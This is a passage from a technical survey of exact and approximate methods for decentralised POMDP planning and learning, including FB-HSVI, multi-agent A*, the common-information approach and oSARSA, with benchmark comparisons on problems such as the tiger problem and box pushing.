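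In the first trial, the planner uses an estimate of 20 for the second step, whatever the first step is, so it chooses the best first step, listening, for an estimated total of −2 + 20 = 18. The second step after listening turns out to be worth only −2, which gives a complete policy worth −4. Opening a door now looks better, at −15 + 20 = 5, because the planner still uses the estimate of 20 for the step that follows. Trials 2 and 3 correct this estimate for each door, and trial 4 closes the gap.

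Merging histories would cut the search to two trials. The value of −2 after both agents listen is also an upper bound on the value after a reset, because the agents cannot do better without what they heard. Opening a door first is therefore worth at most −17, and the planner can rule it out without trying it.

### Why the search ends with an optimal policy

L(b₀) is the value of a policy that the team can carry out, and U(b₀) is never below the optimal value. When the two are equal, that policy is optimal.

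To show that they do meet, Dibangoye and colleagues call an occupancy state finished if it satisfies either stopping criterion. Take the last unfinished occupancy state ξ that a trial visits, and let ξ′ be the finished one that follows it. There are two cases:

- If the bounds at ξ′ are equal, updating ξ makes its bounds equal too, because both become the same reward plus the same value.
- If no continuation from ξ′ can beat the best policy so far, then none from ξ can either. The planner chose the rule leading to ξ′ because it had the highest upper bound at ξ.

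Every trial therefore finishes at least one occupancy state, and there are finitely many to finish because there are finitely many lists of deterministic rules. In the tiger problem at horizon 3, for example, there are 1 + 9 + 729 = 739 lists before the last rule is chosen, so the search needs at most 739 trials. At horizon 4 the limit is about 4.8 million, so in practice the search depends on good bounds to skip most of the lists.

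As in Markov policy search, a planner can also stop early, once the bounds at b₀ are close enough.

### The experiments of 2013 and 2016

In both papers, the search stopped when the bounds were within 0.01 of each other or after 1,000 seconds. The 2016 paper gives the limit as "1000ms", but this must be a mistake, since it lists running times of several hundred seconds. The 2013 experiments ran on a 2.4 GHz dual-core computer with 2 GB of memory.

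The papers compare FB-HSVI with four exact solvers. GMAA*-ICE is a form of multi-agent A*. Incremental policy generation and lossless policy compression build policies backwards from the last step, and the fourth solver uses mixed-integer linear programming. The rivals' times came from other machines, which Dibangoye and colleagues expected to matter only by a small constant factor. Some of those times also exceed 1,000 seconds, so the limit did not apply to them. The table gives results from 2016, all for two agents:

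| Problem | Longest horizon reported for FB-HSVI | Time | Comparison at a shorter horizon: fastest rival | FB-HSVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 10 | 65.6 s | Horizon 4: 72 s | 1.36 s |
| Recycling robots | 100 | 2.9 s | Horizon 5: 72 s | 0.34 s |
| Small grid | 10 | 581 s | Horizon 5: 77 s | 1.39 s |
| Box pushing | 10 | 294 s | Horizon 4: 1,138 s | 0.62 s |
| Mars rovers | 10 | 62.7 s | Horizon 4: 103 s | 0.47 s |
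| Meeting, 3 × 3 grid | 30 | 457 s | none | |
| Broadcast channel | 100 | 473 s | none | |

On the tiger problem at horizon 4, the integer program was the fastest of the other methods, at 72 seconds, and GMAA*-ICE took 108. A faster computer could explain part of a fiftyfold difference but probably not all of it, and the difference on box pushing is more than a thousandfold.

### Which part produced the gain

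Most of the gain at short horizons came from choosing decision rules by constraint optimisation instead of enumerating them. This cut the time to solve the horizon-4 tiger problem from 9,164 to 2.66 seconds. Adding the full history compression roughly halved that, to 1.36 seconds.

Compression matters more as the horizon grows. In the 2013 experiments, it cut solution time from 171 to 24 seconds for the tiger problem at horizon 6, from 752 to 95 seconds for box pushing at horizon 8, and from 259 to 2.9 seconds for recycling robots at horizon 100. Without compression, solving the tiger problem at horizon 7 exceeded the time limit.

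The uncompressed version cannot have used full histories for the recycling result, although the 2013 paper describes it that way. After 99 observations with two possible values each, an agent has 2⁹⁹ possible histories, far too many to store. The program probably still merged equivalent histories and omitted only the further grouping by recent past.

The 2016 paper shows the effect of merging more clearly by testing OHSVI, a version of FB-HSVI that merges nothing. OHSVI took 28.6 seconds to solve the tiger problem at horizon 3, compared with 0.40 seconds for FB-HSVI, and 697 seconds to solve recycling robots at horizon 4, compared with 0.30. It got no further than horizon 4 on any benchmark, so the occupancy MDP alone did not make long horizons feasible.

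### Published values that disagree

Both papers say that their values are within 0.01 of the optimum, yet two of the box-pushing values rose between them. Peralez and colleagues, whose planner chooses rules for one agent at a time, later found a still better policy at horizon 10:

| Horizon | 2013 | 2016 | Peralez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **8** | 191.22 | 191.22 | not tested |
| **9** | 208.19 | 210.27 | not tested |
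| **10** | 220.45 | 223.74 | 224.26 |

A policy achieves 224.26 at horizon 10, so the optimum is at least that high. The 2013 value was therefore at least 3.81 too low, and the 2016 value at least 0.52 too low. At horizon 9, the 2013 value was at least 2.08 too low, and the 2016 value is still unconfirmed.

Neither paper explains the change. If the runs ended with a gap of 0.01, their upper bounds must have been wrong. One possible cause is that the planner merged histories that are not equivalent, so it solved a more restricted problem and treated that problem's value as the true optimum. The error in the 2016 pseudocode for truncation could have this effect, but it is not clear that the program contained it.

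The small-grid results have a similar problem. The values and the rival algorithms' running times in the 2013 table match those for one horizon higher in 2016, so the earlier table probably has its rows mislabelled. After correcting for this, the value at horizon 10 rose from 5.99 to 6.03. The 2013 value of 5.2908 for the tiger problem at horizon 3 looks like a misprint for 5.1908.

The other tiger values can be checked by addition. The tiger is equally likely to be behind either door at every step, so a team can finish one plan, forget what it heard and start another without reducing the second plan's value. The 2016 values for three, four and five steps are 5.1908, 4.8027 and 7.0264, and every value from horizon 6 to horizon 10 is a sum of these. For example, the value for horizon 8 is 12.217, the sum of the three-step and five-step values.

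At horizon 20, joining five three-step plans and one five-step plan gives a value of 32.98. Peralez and colleagues found 30.37 and list 28.75 for FB-HSVI, so neither of those policies is optimal. At horizons 40 and 100, joining short plans gives 67.09 and 170.91, the same as their best results.

FB-HSVI also fell behind on larger problems at long horizons. For box pushing at horizon 40, Peralez and colleagues report a value of 636.28 for FB-HSVI and 941.07 for their own method.

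### Multi-agent A*

Szer, Charpillet and Zilberstein introduced multi-agent A* in 2005. It keeps a list of partial policies, each of which fixes the decision rules for the first few steps. The score of a partial policy is the expected reward of those steps plus an estimate of the reward from the remaining steps. The estimate must never be too low. The algorithm repeatedly removes the partial policy with the highest score, extends it with every possible decision rule for the next step, and adds the results to the list. When a complete policy has the highest score, it is optimal, because no other entry can lead to a better one.

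A partial policy is the list of past rules that the occupancy state replaces, so the two families explore the same tree. FB-HSVI attaches its bounds to occupancy states, so an update on one path can tighten the bounds on another. In multi-agent A*, by contrast, each estimate normally applies to one partial policy, and the list of unexplored policies can fill the memory.

Later versions merged equivalent histories, which made the tiger problem solvable at horizon 5. Generating extensions only as needed raised this to horizon 6. *Recursive Small-Step Multi-Agent A\* for Dec-POMDPs* (Koops, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) changed both the search tree and the estimate.

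The small-step algorithm fixes one action at a time, for one agent and one private history. After one growl in the tiger problem, the ordinary algorithm extends a partial policy in 81 ways. The small-step algorithm makes four successive choices among three actions, and it can abandon a poor choice before making the rest. In an example from the paper, it expands six partial policies and creates 18 new ones instead of 81. But its search tree is much deeper. After two growls, it makes eight successive choices where the ordinary algorithm makes one.

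The new estimate assumes that the agents will share all their observations once, at a chosen step, and then act separately again. After the exchange they have a common belief about the world, so the rest of the task is a shorter Dec-POMDP that starts from that belief. The algorithm solves it by calling itself. If the shared observations are z and lead to the belief b_z, the estimate is

reward before the exchange + Σ P(z) · V(b_z)

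where V is the optimal value of the shorter Dec-POMDP. Suppose both tiger agents listen at the first of three steps and then compare growls. If the growls agree, which happens with probability 0.745, the best two-step plan is to open the door away from them and then listen, for about 15.89. If they disagree, the best plan is to listen twice, for −4. The estimate is

−2 + 0.745 × 15.89 − 0.255 × 4 = 8.8

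The best policy that begins with listening is worth 5.19. For the same partial policy, the POMDP estimate is 13.0 and the MDP estimate is 38, so a single exchange gives a much tighter bound. An earlier exchange tightens the estimate further, because the agents have learned less by then, but it leaves a longer problem to solve. The algorithm can stop solving that problem early, since the highest score on the inner list is always a valid overestimate.

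With these changes, Koops and colleagues solved the tiger problem exactly up to horizon 12 and recycling robots up to horizon 1,500. Earlier exact methods had reached 6 and 80. The longest horizons FB-HSVI solved in 2016 were 10 and 100, but it solved recycling robots at horizon 100 in under three seconds, so 100 was probably not its limit.

### Giving up exactness but keeping an upper bound

*Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (2024) uses the small-step tree to look for good policies at longer horizons. Besides limiting each agent's memory to a window of recent observations, it makes two changes to the search:

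- It limits how many partial policies the search may explore at each stage. Without this limit, a loose estimate would keep the search comparing short partial policies and prevent it from completing any.
- Its estimate plans only the next few steps as a Dec-POMDP. For the remaining steps, it uses the MDP value or simply assumes the highest possible reward.

This search can miss the best policy, so a separate search computes an upper bound on the optimal value by assuming that the agents learn the true state at regular intervals. The agents still act under uncertainty between these moments, which makes the bound tighter than the MDP value. The planner can start again from a known state after each interval, so the number of beliefs it must consider no longer grows exponentially with the horizon.

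For box pushing at horizons up to 100, the policies came within about 1% of the upper bounds. This result is much stronger than a high value alone because it limits how much better any other policy could be. It does not settle the dispute over horizon 10, where 1% of the value is about 2.2, more than the difference between 223.74 and 224.26.

The table compares the furthest results of these methods by the kind of guarantee they provide:

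| Guarantee | Problem | Agents | Horizon | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact** | Tiger | 2 | 12 | Recursive small-step multi-agent A* |
| **Exact** | Recycling robots | 2 | 1,500 | Recursive small-step multi-agent A* |
| **Within 0.01, as reported** | Broadcast channel | 2 | 100 | FB-HSVI |
| **Within 0.01, as reported** | Mars rovers | 2 | 10 | FB-HSVI |
| **Within about 1%** | Box pushing | 2 | 100 | Approximate multi-agent A* |
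| **None at the reported values** | Recycling robots | 7 | 10 | One agent at a time |

The long horizons were reached on problems where agents need little memory, and the seven-agent result has no upper bound, so it is unclear how close it is to optimal. Larger teams or state spaces have so far required further assumptions about the problem, such as the independence that allowed exact planning for up to 14 agents.

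### Worlds without random outcomes

One such assumption is that chance affects only the starting state. After that, each joint action has only one possible outcome and one possible joint observation. In *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2026), You, Schutz and colleagues developed a solver for such problems, which they first released in August 2025.

Like the method of Nair and colleagues, the solver, IDPP, improves one agent's policy at a time while holding the others fixed. If the other agents' policies are deterministic, the remaining agent faces a POMDP that is also deterministic. The agent's observations can only rule out possible starting states, and specialised solvers exploit this. To get a first policy for each agent, IDPP assumes that that agent's teammates can see the state and follow an MDP policy.

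In one of the test problems, two agents cross a grid of roads, some of which may be blocked. An agent discovers whether a road is blocked only when it reaches one end of it, but it can see where its partner goes and draw conclusions from that. Each agent receives 500 for reaching its goal, minus a penalty for the distance it travels, so no policy can achieve a return above 1,000. The largest version has more than 10 million world states and about 1,800 possible observations per agent. On that version, IDPP reached an average return of 873 in about 28 minutes, compared with 531 in 69 minutes for the best earlier planner that could handle it.

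This state space is far larger than those in the standard benchmarks. IDPP does not guarantee an optimal policy, because it stops when no agent can improve the result by changing only its own policy. On the smallest road problem, an earlier planner of the same kind did slightly better, scoring 918 to IDPP's 913, but it took 24 seconds instead of 2.

You and colleagues also tried the original multi-agent A*, which ran out of memory at horizon 10 on the smallest road problem. They conclude that planning over distributions of joint histories may be impractical for large problems, even deterministic ones. The experiment doesn't establish this, because they didn't test FB-HSVI or the 2023 version of multi-agent A*.

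The number of decision rules is a much bigger obstacle here than the size of the occupancy state. Under a deterministic joint policy, each starting state leads to exactly one world state and one joint history. The occupancy state therefore has at most one non-zero entry per starting state, which means at most 32 in the smallest road problem and 16,384 in the largest. But in the smallest problem, if each agent can distinguish all 32 starting states and has five actions, there are 5⁶⁴, or about 5 × 10⁴⁴, joint rules for a single step.

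### Teams of interchangeable agents

Planners can also solve larger problems by exploiting symmetry between agents. In their August 2026 work on policy counting, Karabulut and Braun divide the team into groups whose members have the same actions and observations. Swapping the actions or observations of two members of the same group must not affect the transitions, rewards or observation probabilities.

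An earlier approach counted how many agents took each action and received each observation. This shrank the model but enlarged the policy space, because a policy had to specify a response to every combination of observation counts. Karabulut and Braun instead give each agent a policy based on its own observations and count how many agents follow each policy.

They adapt the backward method of Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein to these counts. The adapted method builds one set of candidate policies per group, evaluates each policy against every possible count of the other agents' policies, and deletes the dominated ones. The result is the same as for the original problem. If the number of groups, the action and observation sets and the horizon are fixed, the running time is polynomial in the number of agents.

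The horizon still limits the method severely. With two actions and two observations, twelve interchangeable agents have 50,388 possible policy counts at horizon 2, as calculated earlier. At horizon 3, each agent has 128 policies and the number of counts rises to about 6.7 × 10¹⁶, which is far fewer than the 1.9 × 10²⁵ joint policies but still too many to list. Karabulut and Braun note that counting helps only when the team is large enough to justify the overhead, and their evidence consists of complexity proofs rather than running times.

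## Partial sharing: from occupancy states back to belief states

Teams that cannot talk freely can often share some information, such as a delayed report or a signal that everyone hears. The occupancy MDP covers such a team if the modeller adds each shared message to every agent's private history. But the planner then has to choose actions for all possible messages at once, although the agents will know which one arrived. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) shows how to plan for each message separately, using a method called the common-information approach.

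### A coordinator that sees only what everyone knows

The common information at step t, written cₜ, is what every agent knows and knows that the others know. Whatever else agent i remembers is its private information, ℓⁱ. Nayyar and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees the common information but nobody's private information. At each step, the coordinator gives every agent a prescription, a map from private information to actions. Each agent then takes the action that its prescription assigns to its private information.

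A one-step example from the paper shows how much this shrinks the search. Two agents see a common binary signal, each also sees a private binary signal, and each then picks one of two actions. An agent's strategy assigns an action to each of the four combinations of signals it might see, so each agent has 2⁴ = 16 strategies and the pair has 256. The coordinator sees the common signal before choosing prescriptions. For each of that signal's two values, it compares 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of prescriptions, which makes 32 in total.

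Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, explain why the coordinator has to issue maps instead of actions. To find their strategies from a single Bellman equation, the agents must all be able to compute its state, so the state can depend only on common information. An agent that chose its action from this state alone would ignore its private information. At each step, the coordinator must therefore choose functions that map each agent's private information to an action.

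### The coordinator's belief and its update

The coordinator faces an ordinary POMDP. The hidden state is the world state together with all the agents' private information ℓ. The coordinator's actions are prescriptions γ, and its observations are whatever becomes common after each step. Its belief is

ρₜ(s, ℓ) = P(sₜ = s, ℓₜ = ℓ | cₜ, γ₀, …, γₜ₋₁)

Suppose the coordinator issues γ, and the information y then becomes common. The new belief is

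ρₜ₊₁(s′, ℓ′) ∝ Σ ρₜ(s, ℓ) · p(s′ | s, γ(ℓ)) · o(z | γ(ℓ), s′)

The sum runs over every s, ℓ and joint observation z that would make y common and leave ℓ′ private. The terms are those of the occupancy-state update. The difference is that the coordinator discards the cases that y rules out and rescales the rest to add up to one, as in a belief update. Bellman's equation is

Vₜ(ρ) = max over γ of [ Σ ρ(s, ℓ) · r(s, γ(ℓ)) + Σ P(y | ρ, γ) · Vₜ₊₁(ρ′) ]

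where ρ′ is the belief that follows y. The planner knows how likely each y is but not which one will occur, so the transitions are random. As in any POMDP, the optimal value is piecewise linear and convex in the belief, and existing POMDP algorithms apply.

Mahajan and Mannan give an example with two devices that share a radio channel. Each can store one packet and sees only its own buffer, but both learn afterwards who transmitted. If either did, both also learn whether the channel was busy. Packets arrive at the two devices independently, so besides the shared history a device needs to remember only whether it has a packet now. A prescription specifies only whether the device transmits if it has a packet.

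Suppose device 1 has a packet with probability 0.6, and a new one arrives at each step with probability 0.3. The coordinator tells device 1 to transmit if it can and device 2 to stay silent. The probability that device 1 has a packet at the next step then depends on what happens:

- If device 1 stays silent, its buffer must have been empty, so the probability is 0.3.
- If it transmits and the channel is idle, the packet leaves and the probability is also 0.3.
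- If it transmits and the channel is busy, the packet stays and the probability is 1.

If the coordinator had told device 1 to stay silent no matter what, its silence would carry no information, and the probability would rise to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72. The same silence leads to different beliefs under different prescriptions, so anyone interpreting it has to know the prescription.

### Why each agent can compute this belief while acting

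No coordinator has to exist. Before the task begins, the planner gives every agent the whole plan, which specifies the prescriptions for each belief that the coordinator might hold. Starting from b₀, each agent then repeats three operations:

1. Look up the current belief ρ in the plan and read off everyone's prescriptions.
2. Apply its own prescription to its private information, and act.
3. Use the prescriptions and the new common information y to compute the next belief.

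All the agents use the same inputs, so they always compute the same ρ. Their own beliefs about the world generally differ because those beliefs also depend on each agent's private information. Nayyar and colleagues prove that every plan for the coordinator corresponds to a joint policy for the original team with the same expected cost, and vice versa. The team can therefore do as well without a coordinator as with one.

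Some optimal joint policy therefore uses the common information only through ρ. The agents have to adopt this form together, because if agent 2 acted on details of the common information that ρ omits, agent 1 might need those details to predict agent 2's actions.

The third operation also requires that common information never disappears. Mahajan and Mannan therefore count information as common only if every agent knows it now and at every later step.

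### The two ends of the scale

The update contains both earlier kinds of planning as special cases:

| | Agents share nothing | Agents share everything at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Private information** | Each agent's whole private history | None |
| **Prescriptions** | A decentralised decision rule | A joint action |
| **New common information y** | None | The joint observation |
| **Coordinator's belief ρ** | The occupancy state | The joint belief |
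| **Transitions** | Deterministic | Random |

If the agents share nothing, there is no y to condition on. Every case stays in the sum, the rescaling has no effect, and the update is the same as for the occupancy state. If they share everything, ℓ is empty and γ(ℓ) is a joint action a. The update is then the rescaled value of o(z | a, s′) · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · ρ(s), which is the ordinary belief update.

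*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* classifies both the occupancy MDP and the coordinator's POMDP as exact reductions, so the choice between them affects only the amount of computation. An occupancy-state planner could also solve the fully shared problem, but it would have to track the probability of every pair of world state and joint history. The coordinator tracks only the probability of each world state given the joint history that occurred.

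The common-information approach also covers tasks without a fixed end. If the agents' private information takes finitely many values, the coordinator can use the same rule at every step without loss. When the agents share nothing, the occupancy state still changes from step to step, so the coordinator may prescribe different decision rules over time.

### Witsenhausen's standard form

Witsenhausen described the extreme case of no sharing in 1973. *Common Knowledge and Sequential Team Problems* (Nayyar and Teneketzis, 2019) explains his standard form as the problem of a designer who knows the model and the probabilities of all random inputs but observes nothing. The designer chooses the team's decision rules one after another, treating every decision as if a different agent made it. The designer's state is the probability distribution over the random inputs and the decisions made so far.

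An example from the same paper shows why the designer needs this distribution. Agent 1 sees a fair coin, worth 0 or 1, and picks 0 or 1. Agent 2 sees only agent 1's choice and must name the sum of the coin and that choice. Two plans always succeed. In the first, agent 1 copies the coin and agent 2 doubles what it sees. In the second, agent 1 picks the opposite of the coin and agent 2 always answers 1. If the agents mix the two plans, agent 2's answer is always wrong by 1. Agent 2's best rule therefore depends on agent 1's rule. The designer can choose it from the distribution, because the coin and agent 1's choice are always equal under the first plan and always different under the second.

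The standard form already had a planner without observations, decision rules as actions, and a distribution that changes deterministically. Its planner also chose one rule at a time, as in the work of Peralez and colleagues half a century later. However, Witsenhausen did not show that the Bellman equation is well defined for problems with continuous observations and actions. Yüksel (2018) notes this in *A Universal Dynamic Program and Refined Existence Results for Decentralized Stochastic Control* and gives a reformulation for which the equation is well defined. The problem does not arise in a finite Dec-POMDP, because each maximum is over finitely many deterministic rules.

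Nayyar and Teneketzis write that when agents have no common knowledge, a decomposition of this kind "appears to have limited value", since it only rewrites the search for strategies as a sequence of steps. That is a fair judgement of the construction on its own, since planners that used it without merging histories could handle only very short horizons. The occupancy-state papers made it useful for computation by proving that the value function is piecewise linear and convex, and by providing bounds that carry over from one distribution to another and lossless ways to merge histories.

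### Observations that arrive late

Suppose every agent broadcasts its observations, which arrive k steps later. At step t, everyone knows the joint history up to step t − k and can compute the joint belief for that step. Each agent's private information is its last k observations. The team is in much the same position as one that started a Dec-POMDP from that joint belief k steps ago.

A planner could describe this situation by the old joint belief and the decision rules used since. Oliehoek proved that the distribution over the current world state and the last k joint observations can replace both. At each step, the oldest of these joint observations becomes common information. The planner conditions the distribution on it, drops it from the private part and adds the newest joint observation. Nayyar and colleagues obtain the same statistic, with recent actions included, as a special case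 of ρ.

The size of this distribution depends on the delay, not the horizon. For the tiger problem it has at most 2 · 4ᵏ entries, but the number of prescriptions still grows doubly exponentially with the delay. Oliehoek's experiments cover only teams without communication, so they do not show how much the statistic helps when messages are delayed.

The three-step tiger problem shows the effect of a one-step delay. Both agents listen twice, for −4. Just before the last step, they learn each other's first growl, while the second growls are still private. There are two cases:

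- The first growls agree, with probability 0.745. The common belief about the tiger's side is then 0.97, and the best prescription is for both agents to open the door away from those growls whatever they heard second. This is worth 17.89.
- The first growls disagree, with probability 0.255. The common belief is back at even odds, and the best prescription is for both to listen, for −2.

The total is −4 + 0.745 × 17.89 − 0.255 × 2, or about 8.8. This lies between the values for the other delays:

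| Delay | What the agents have shared before the last step | Value |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | Both growls | 13.0 |
| **One step** | The first growl | 8.8 |
| **Two steps or more** | Nothing | 5.19 |

With a one-step delay, the coordinator can store even less. Nayyar and colleagues point out that ρ need not include the latest observations, because the observation model gives their probabilities for each world state. In the example, the coordinator needs only the last joint action and the probability that the tiger is on the left.

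Agents may instead share, at regular intervals, everything they have seen. The coordinator's belief then shrinks to a joint belief at each exchange and grows again until the next. An earlier method for this case applied Bellman's equation only at the exchanges, so it had to choose all the prescriptions for an interval together. The common-information approach chooses them one step at a time.

### One agent that sees what the other sees

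Sharing can also go in one direction. Suppose agent 2 receives all of agent 1's observations immediately, while agent 1 learns nothing from agent 2. Everything agent 1 knows is then common information, and only agent 2 has private information. Agent 2 knows the joint history, so it can compute the joint belief. Histories that lead to the same joint belief leave agent 2 in the same position, so the planner can merge them. The planner then needs only a probability for each joint belief that agent 2 might hold. *ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* accordingly describes the occupancy state under one-sided sharing as a distribution over belief states.

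In the two-step tiger problem, suppose both agents listen and agent 1 hears a growl from the left. The coordinator knows this and considers two possibilities. With probability 0.745, agent 2 also heard left, and its belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.97. With probability 0.255, agent 2 heard right, and its belief is 0.5. The best prescription is for both agents to open the right door, whatever agent 2 heard. If agent 2 heard right, both agents opening that door is worth −15, while agent 1 opening it alone is worth −46.

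The last step is therefore worth 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 50 = 9.5, and the whole task 7.5. The value is −4 without sharing and 10.8 with full sharing, so one-way sharing closes more than three quarters of the gap. Agent 2 doesn't use the growl it hears, so the benefit comes entirely from knowing which door its partner will open.

The same reasoning extends to a hierarchy in which agent 3 sees everything agent 2 sees, and agent 2 sees everything agent 1 sees. Agent 3 knows the joint belief, while agent 2 has only a distribution over joint beliefs. The coordinator knows what agent 1 knows, so its statistic is a distribution over the distributions agent 2 might hold. Each further level adds another layer. Every agent can predict exactly what the agents below it will do, so among its teammates' actions it is uncertain only about those of the agents above it.

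### Communication at random

A link may also work only some of the time. Suppose that after both tiger agents listen, they can compare growls with probability q, and both know whether the link worked. The coordinator's next belief is a joint belief if it did and the eight-entry occupancy state if it did not. Over two steps, the team can expect

−2 + q · 12.815 − (1 − q) · 2

This rises in a straight line from −4 for agents that never communicate to 10.815 for agents that always do.

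In March 2026, Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray introduced a general model of this kind in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*. The chance of communicating can depend on the world state and the joint action, so agents may go somewhere or do something to communicate. Agents that can communicate pool their histories on a shared blackboard and follow a joint policy based on it. The others act on their own memories. The model works with these memories directly, rather than with occupancy states.

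Al-Husseini and colleagues state that their model is equivalent to both the Dec-POMDP and the POMDP with a central controller. Both are special cases of their model, the Dec-POMDP when communication is never possible and the centrally controlled POMDP when it always is. However, their construction lets a central controller imitate the agents' policies but does not stop it from doing better, so for planning their model is not equivalent to the centrally controlled POMDP. They also conclude that the new model is NEXP-complete, like the Dec-POMDP, so occasional communication does not remove the worst-case difficulty.

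Their exact planner extends the recursive small-step search of Koops and colleagues. It keeps joint histories for the cases in which the agents have communicated and private histories for the rest. The table gives some of the optimal values:

| Problem | Where or when agents can communicate | Horizon | Never communicate | Semi-decentralised | Always communicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tiger** | Sometimes, after both listen | 10 | 15.18 | 34.72 | 60.51 |
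| **Firefighting** | When both fight the same fire | 5 | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 |
| **Box pushing** | When both are in a marked area | 4 | 98.59 | 99.56 | 99.56 |
| **Mars rovers** | Near sites that one rover can survey | 6 | 18.62 | 18.62 | 20.07 |
| **Mars rovers** | Near sites that both must drill together | 6 | 18.62 | 20.06 | 20.07 |
| **Medical evacuation** | At certain points near the pickup and the hospital | 7 | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 |

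The appendix says that the tiger agents hear correctly 75% of the time, but the values without communication match those for the usual 85%.

The two Mars versions differ only in where the rovers can communicate. Communicating at the drilling sites, where the rovers have to act together, gives almost all the benefit of constant communication, while communicating at the survey sites, where one rover is enough, gives none at this horizon. In firefighting, even constant communication hardly helps.

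Communication can make planning faster or slower. For the tiger problem at horizon 10, the planner took 271 seconds without communication and less than one second with it. For the Mars rovers at horizon 6, adding links at the survey sites increased the time from 4 to 143 seconds. On the evacuation problem at horizon 8, the semi-decentralised search exceeded its 16 GB memory limit, while the search without communication finished in 156 seconds. Al-Husseini and colleagues attribute the slowdowns to the small number of equivalent histories in these problems, which leaves little to merge.

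## Learning with occupancy states

The planners described so far have the full model and compute every occupancy state exactly. A learner has only sampled runs of the task, from a simulator or from the agents' own experience. A planner with the full model may still face too many hidden hands or histories to list. Both need substitutes for the exact occupancy state, the value function over occupancy states, and the search through decision rules.

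### Occupancy-state SARSA

*Learning to Act in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Dibangoye and Buffet, 2018) replaced all of these in oSARSA, the algorithm that Peralez and colleagues later adapted. oSARSA builds on SARSA, a standard MDP algorithm that estimates the value of the policy it is following and improves that policy as it goes. One central learner chooses the rules for the whole team during training.

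To estimate the occupancy states of a joint policy, the learner runs the policy many times. Its estimate of ξₜ(s, θ) is the fraction of runs in which the world was in state s and the agents had joint history θ at step t. In the tiger problem, after both agents listen once, the exact probability that the tiger is on the left and both agents hear it on the left is 0.36125. With 10,000 runs, the sample size in the experiments, the estimate is typically off by about 0.005. A learner that cannot observe the world state can count only joint histories.

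Dibangoye and Buffet bound the sampling error by 2T/√K for K runs and horizon T. That rate can hold for a single average, such as the expected reward of one policy, but not for the whole distribution. By the last step of a ten-step tiger task, the occupancy state can have 524,288 non-zero entries, and 10,000 runs can sample at most 10,000 of them. The experiments avoid this problem by keeping only the most recent steps of each history, three for the tiger problem and one for box pushing.

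The value function is simple because oSARSA stores only the value of its current joint policy, which is linear in the occupancy state. For each step it keeps a function qₜ(s, θ, a), the expected reward if the team takes joint action a in state s after joint history θ and then follows the current policy. When a run continues to state s′ and joint history θ′ with reward r, the learner changes qₜ(s, θ, a) by a small fraction of

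r + qₜ₊₁(s′, θ′, a′) − qₜ(s, θ, a)

where a′ is the joint action that the current policy prescribes after θ′. The function can be a table, a weighted sum of features or a neural network. Keeping only one makes each update cheap, but it approximates the optimal value well only near the occupancy states that the current policy visits, so the learner may need many more updates.

To improve the policy, the learner uses its estimate of ξ and an integer program like the one described earlier to find the rule d that maximises Σ ξ(s, θ) · qₜ(s, θ, d(θ)). Sometimes it picks a random rule instead, to explore. For continuous actions, *Learning to Act in Continuous Dec-POMDPs* (Dibangoye and Buffet, 2018) replaces the integer program with a gradient method. The learner then tests the new policy on fresh runs. It switches only if the lower end of the confidence interval for the new policy's value is at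 least as high as the upper end for the old policy's value.

### What the convergence theorem requires

Dibangoye and Buffet prove that oSARSA converges with probability 1 to the value function of an optimal joint policy under three conditions:

- The size of the updates shrinks at a suitable rate.
- The estimates of occupancy states and rewards are accurate.
- The learner tries every decision rule at every reachable occupancy state infinitely often.

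They acknowledge that the accuracy condition holds only when the model is available, so the theorem does not cover learning from experience alone. The exploration condition is even more demanding, because it requires the learner to try every deterministic joint policy. The proof uses this to show that the learner must find an optimal one. The tiger problem has about 3.8 × 10²⁹ joint policies at horizon 5, but the experiments stopped after 100,000 episodes or five hours, so the theorem does not explain why the method works in practice.

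### Benchmark results

The table compares oSARSA with REINFORCE, in which each agent adjusts its own policy by following an estimated gradient, and with the planner FB-HSVI, which has the full model:

| Problem | Horizon | REINFORCE | oSARSA | FB-HSVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 4 | 4.6 | 4.80 | 4.80 |
| Tiger | 5 | 2.2 | 6.99 | 7.02 |
| Tiger | 6 | 0.3 | 2.34 | 10.38 |
| Meeting, 3 × 3 grid | 10 | 4.66 | 4.69 | 4.68 |
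| Box pushing | 10 | 54.7 | 218.39 | 223.74 |
| Box pushing | no fixed end | 58.9 | 144.57 | 224.43 |

REINFORCE does well on the grid, where the agents hardly depend on each other, and badly on box pushing, where they must act together. On the tiger problem, oSARSA falls from near the optimum at horizon 5 to less than a quarter of the optimum at horizon 6. Playing the best three-step plan twice earns 10.38, and oSARSA's short memory is enough for this, because an agent needs to remember only the last two growls it heard. The search must therefore have failed to find this policy.

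The sequential version by Peralez and colleagues does much better. Its value of 170.91 on the tiger problem at horizon 100 is also well above the 120.30 that Sinha and colleagues reported in April 2026. But Peralez and colleagues compute the occupancy states from a known model, so their gains come from better search rather than better learning.

Their comparison also included a simple learner, independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns the value of its own actions and treats its teammates as part of the environment. On box pushing, it scored almost as much as the sequential planner at horizon 10 (223.48 against 224.26) but far less at horizon 40 (283.79 against 941.07).

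### Public beliefs in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, who see everyone's cards except their own. Together they build five piles, one per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and score a point for each card, up to a maximum of 25. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a hint token to tell a teammate which of their cards have a certain colour or rank. All actions are public, so players can agree on conventions that give a hint more than its literal meaning.

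The coordinator's belief from the previous section fits this game well but is far too large to compute with directly. Two players can start with 6.2 × 10¹³ pairs of hands. A prescription must give the acting player an action for each hand the partner might hold. With nearly ten million possible hands and about 20 actions, there are roughly 20 to the power of ten million prescriptions.

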